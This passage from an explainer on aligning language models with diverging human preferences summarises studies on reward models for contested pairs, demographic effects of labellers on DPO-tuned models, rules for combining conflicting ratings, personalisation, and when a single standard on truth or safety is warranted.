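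### How reward models score contested pairs

An ideal reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are split between them. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each. The gap between the two responses' scores was similar whether people disagreed or agreed about the pair. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice made the models less confident overall, as expected from the mathematics of soft labels. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, the average probability the models gave to the preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. But the models still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

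AI judges behaved similarly. The table shows how often one picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| How people had labelled the pair | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1 | 64.6 |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6 | 51.9 |
| Contested | 73.8 | 57.3 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0 | 65.0 |

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. The difference between two responses' rewards follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 counts as a strong preference.

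Suppose the average difference is zero. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the two responses a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that 23% will strongly prefer the first response and another 23% the second. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

The researchers measured how well each model detected contested pairs using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher "contested" score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for an ordinary reward model to 0.615 for one that predicted a mean and variance. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 for a model that predicted the spread of people's scores from one to five. Both models lost little or no accuracy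 at picking the preferred response.

Some of the gain reflects a weak baseline, whose AUROC of 0.458 is worse than guessing. Reversing its rule, so that large reward gaps are treated as signs of disagreement, would have given 0.542. An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for a developer to rely on the model alone. It could help choose which pairs to send to more labellers, but it would miss many contested pairs and flag many that people agree on.

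Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier detected a conflict between two sets of labeling instructions by training a reward model to predict a spread of possible rewards for each response. Half of the labels in Anthropic's HH data reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't show which is which. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The model that predicted a spread preferred it 32% of the time, but this fell to 13% when the researchers scored each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted rewards. This rule marks down answers that are very good by one standard and terrible by the other, because their lowest predicted rewards are low. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was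 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

### How labellers' backgrounds change the tuned model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

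The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

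These differences are small but fairly consistent, though it's less clear that they are improvements. GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do, in which case models trained on their ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Ali and colleagues checked the automated scores against two experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this can't rule out a bias common to the experts' scores and GPT-4o-mini's.

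The rule the researchers used to combine conflicting ratings made a larger difference. Each response had about three raters, and the next table shows how much training reduced toxicity under each of five rules.

| Rule for conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
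| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority votes discard. The amount of training data complicates the comparison, because keeping every rating gives the most and requiring unanimity gives the least. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both leave one rating per response, and averaging did clearly better. If two people call a response mildly acceptable and a third finds it very toxic, an average moves towards the third person's view but a majority vote ignores it.

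However, the experiment's only measure of success is lower toxicity. It doesn't test whether the people who were outvoted liked the resulting model any better.

### What developers can do with the differences

The coffee example gives a rough idea of how the main approaches differ.

| Approach | What the developer needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | several labels per pair | still lukewarm |
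| Record who gave each label | labeller identities | iced or hot, whichever has the higher average utility |
| Learn a spread of rewards | labels that show disagreement | a warning that temperature divides people |
| Personalise | information about each user | iced for one person and hot for the other |
| Set a rule | a written policy | the model asks which the customer wants |

Once a developer has paid for the labels, keeping all of them costs little and shows how large the minority is. But unless the developer also records who gave each label, training still follows the Borda count.

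Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, which gives an approximate correction to DPO. A complete correction needs much more information. If every group labels every pair, a developer can learn the average reward by training only on unanimous pairs. In the 60–40 example, a panel of three people from the larger group and two from the smaller one would favour B by 12 to 1 when unanimous, but it would be unanimous on only about one pair in 2,100.

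Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss that trains the policy directly can use the pairs on which the groups disagree and still guarantee finding the best policy. They suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data for ordinary DPO. This uses all the labels but requires more training.

Average reward also depends on a debatable assumption. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who always makes the same choice appears to care more than someone who wavers, but may just be more decisive. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a given difference in utility affects everyone's choices equally and that everyone has the same range of utilities, which may not hold for real labelers. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to weigh people against one another is a social and political question, and that a policymaker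 might give disadvantaged people more weight. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses another problem, that a high average can hide a group that does badly.

Personalisation avoids much of this for questions of taste, but it is difficult to find out what each user wants. Demographic information is a poor substitute for asking, because a model that guessed a user's standards from their gender or politics would often be wrong. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa.

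A single model can also offer variety. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tries to match the spread of a model's answers to the spread of human values. By its account, few papers have attempted this. The approach would suit a researcher simulating a survey. For coffee, it would mean serving hot or iced at random, so half of the customers would get the wrong one. Another option is an "Overton" response, which presents several reasonable answers together. Chua and colleagues' Malaysian data suggest that a majority would often accept more than one answer. The first of their three responses was the most accepted on 57 prompts and the third on only 14, but majorities accepted the first on 79 prompts and the third on 73.

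Finally, a developer can set a rule for what the model does when people disagree, such as asking for clarification or refusing if anyone thinks it should. Ordinary evaluations may penalise models that follow such rules. Among contested MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, an AI judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In all 21 cases where one model complied and another refused, the judge preferred the response that complied. Responses that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving contested prompts out of general benchmarks, so that models don't lose marks for following a reasonable policy.

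### The case for a single standard

Some questions shouldn't have different answers for different people. If a fifth of labellers believe a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause, giving them the answer they prefer would misinform them. Averaging utilities doesn't solve this either, because people can strongly prefer a false answer. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

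A factual question can have more than one correct answer, even under a single standard of truth. For example, a good response about the date of Malaysia's independence could explain both 1957 and 1963, but 1975 would be wrong however many labellers chose it. For factual questions, a developer needs labellers who can check the answer, and should treat a well-supported correction as better evidence than a large majority.

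The argument about safety is different because a preference label records what the labeller wants, while the harm from instructions for a weapon falls mostly on other people. Someone who badly wants those instructions would also count for a lot in an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though ignoring strong preferences is what went wrong in the Pell Grant example. A developer can't distinguish the two cases from the labels alone, and has to judge whether the minority is asking for something it needs or for something that would hurt others.

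The main objection is that somebody must set the standard, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. Ali and colleagues argue that safety judgements themselves reflect particular backgrounds, and their raters differed over what counts as toxic. The objection is weaker for a rule against helping with weapons than for a rule about rude language, where people disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. For rude language, a developer could set a limit for everyone and let users choose a stricter one.
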